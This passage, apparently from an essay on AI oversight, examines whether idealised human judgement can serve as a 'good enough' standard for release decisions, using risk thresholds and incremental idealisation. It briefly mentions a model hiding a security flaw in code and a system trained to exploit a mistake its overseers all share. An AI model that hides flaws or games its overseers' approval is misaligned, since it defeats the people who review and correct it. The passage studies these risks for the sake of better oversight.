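Real decisions often combine all three. To decide whether to release an AI system, developers may need to know whether a piece of monitoring code meets its specification, how often the system will misbehave, and how much risk is acceptable given its benefits. A proof checker may answer part of the first question, and tests can provide evidence on the second. Only the third would then need idealised human judgement to define its answer. People would still choose the specification and the tests, but they could be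 wrong about these in the ordinary sense.

### A verdict that is good enough

Oversight may not need a uniquely right answer. Christiano writes that he would happily settle for a very good one. If people could build a machine much more productive than any combination of humans, they could ask it to design a better successor. He thinks adults' considered judgement is probably much wiser than their present judgement, even if they turn out to be like four-year-olds on some subjects.

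The article co-written by crazy88 defends Yudkowsky's proposal in a similar way. A philosopher's definition of value must give a plausible answer in every case, whereas the designers of an AI system need only an estimate accurate enough to lead to a good future. A parliament of simulated selves could help produce such an estimate even if it were a poor definition of value.

Limiting the verdict to the question under review answers many of the philosophical objections. A reviewer checking whether a model has hidden a security flaw in some code doesn't need to compare every possible life. If all reasonable versions of the idealised human would reject a plan as disastrous, a reviewer can reject it without deciding which version is best.

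One of Carlsmith's readers suggested approaching the ideal in small steps. People would first remove the most urgent dangers and obvious sources of error, and would then be better placed to choose the next improvement. Carlsmith thought this was reasonable. But the reader acknowledged that even early steps involve value judgements, since they can shift the balance of power between groups or between one person's conflicting desires.

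The main objection is that "good enough" also needs a standard. Suppose ten versions of the ideal judge set different limits on the yearly chance of a serious accident, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. All ten would accept a system with a risk of 1 in 100,000 and reject one with a risk of 1 in 10, but they would disagree about one at 1 in 1,000. Such cases may be common, because safety takes time and money, and developers have little commercial reason to go far beyond the limit they must meet. Wei Dai's objection to Irving's error bound, that nobody can measure an error rate without true answers, applies here too.

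Developers could require all ten versions to approve. This would make the verdict definite again, but the strictest version could then reject systems that the other nine would accept. That may be reasonable when a mistake could be catastrophic. The requirement would not protect against a mistake that all ten share, and a system trained to win their approval might find one.

Idealising human judgment in small steps doesn't avoid the need for a standard either. Each group of overseers might approve a slight change in how the next group judges, but after a hundred changes the last group might judge in a way that the first would have refused. The first group might see this as corruption, even if the last group thought the first had been ignorant. To decide who was right, we would need to know which changes were corrections.
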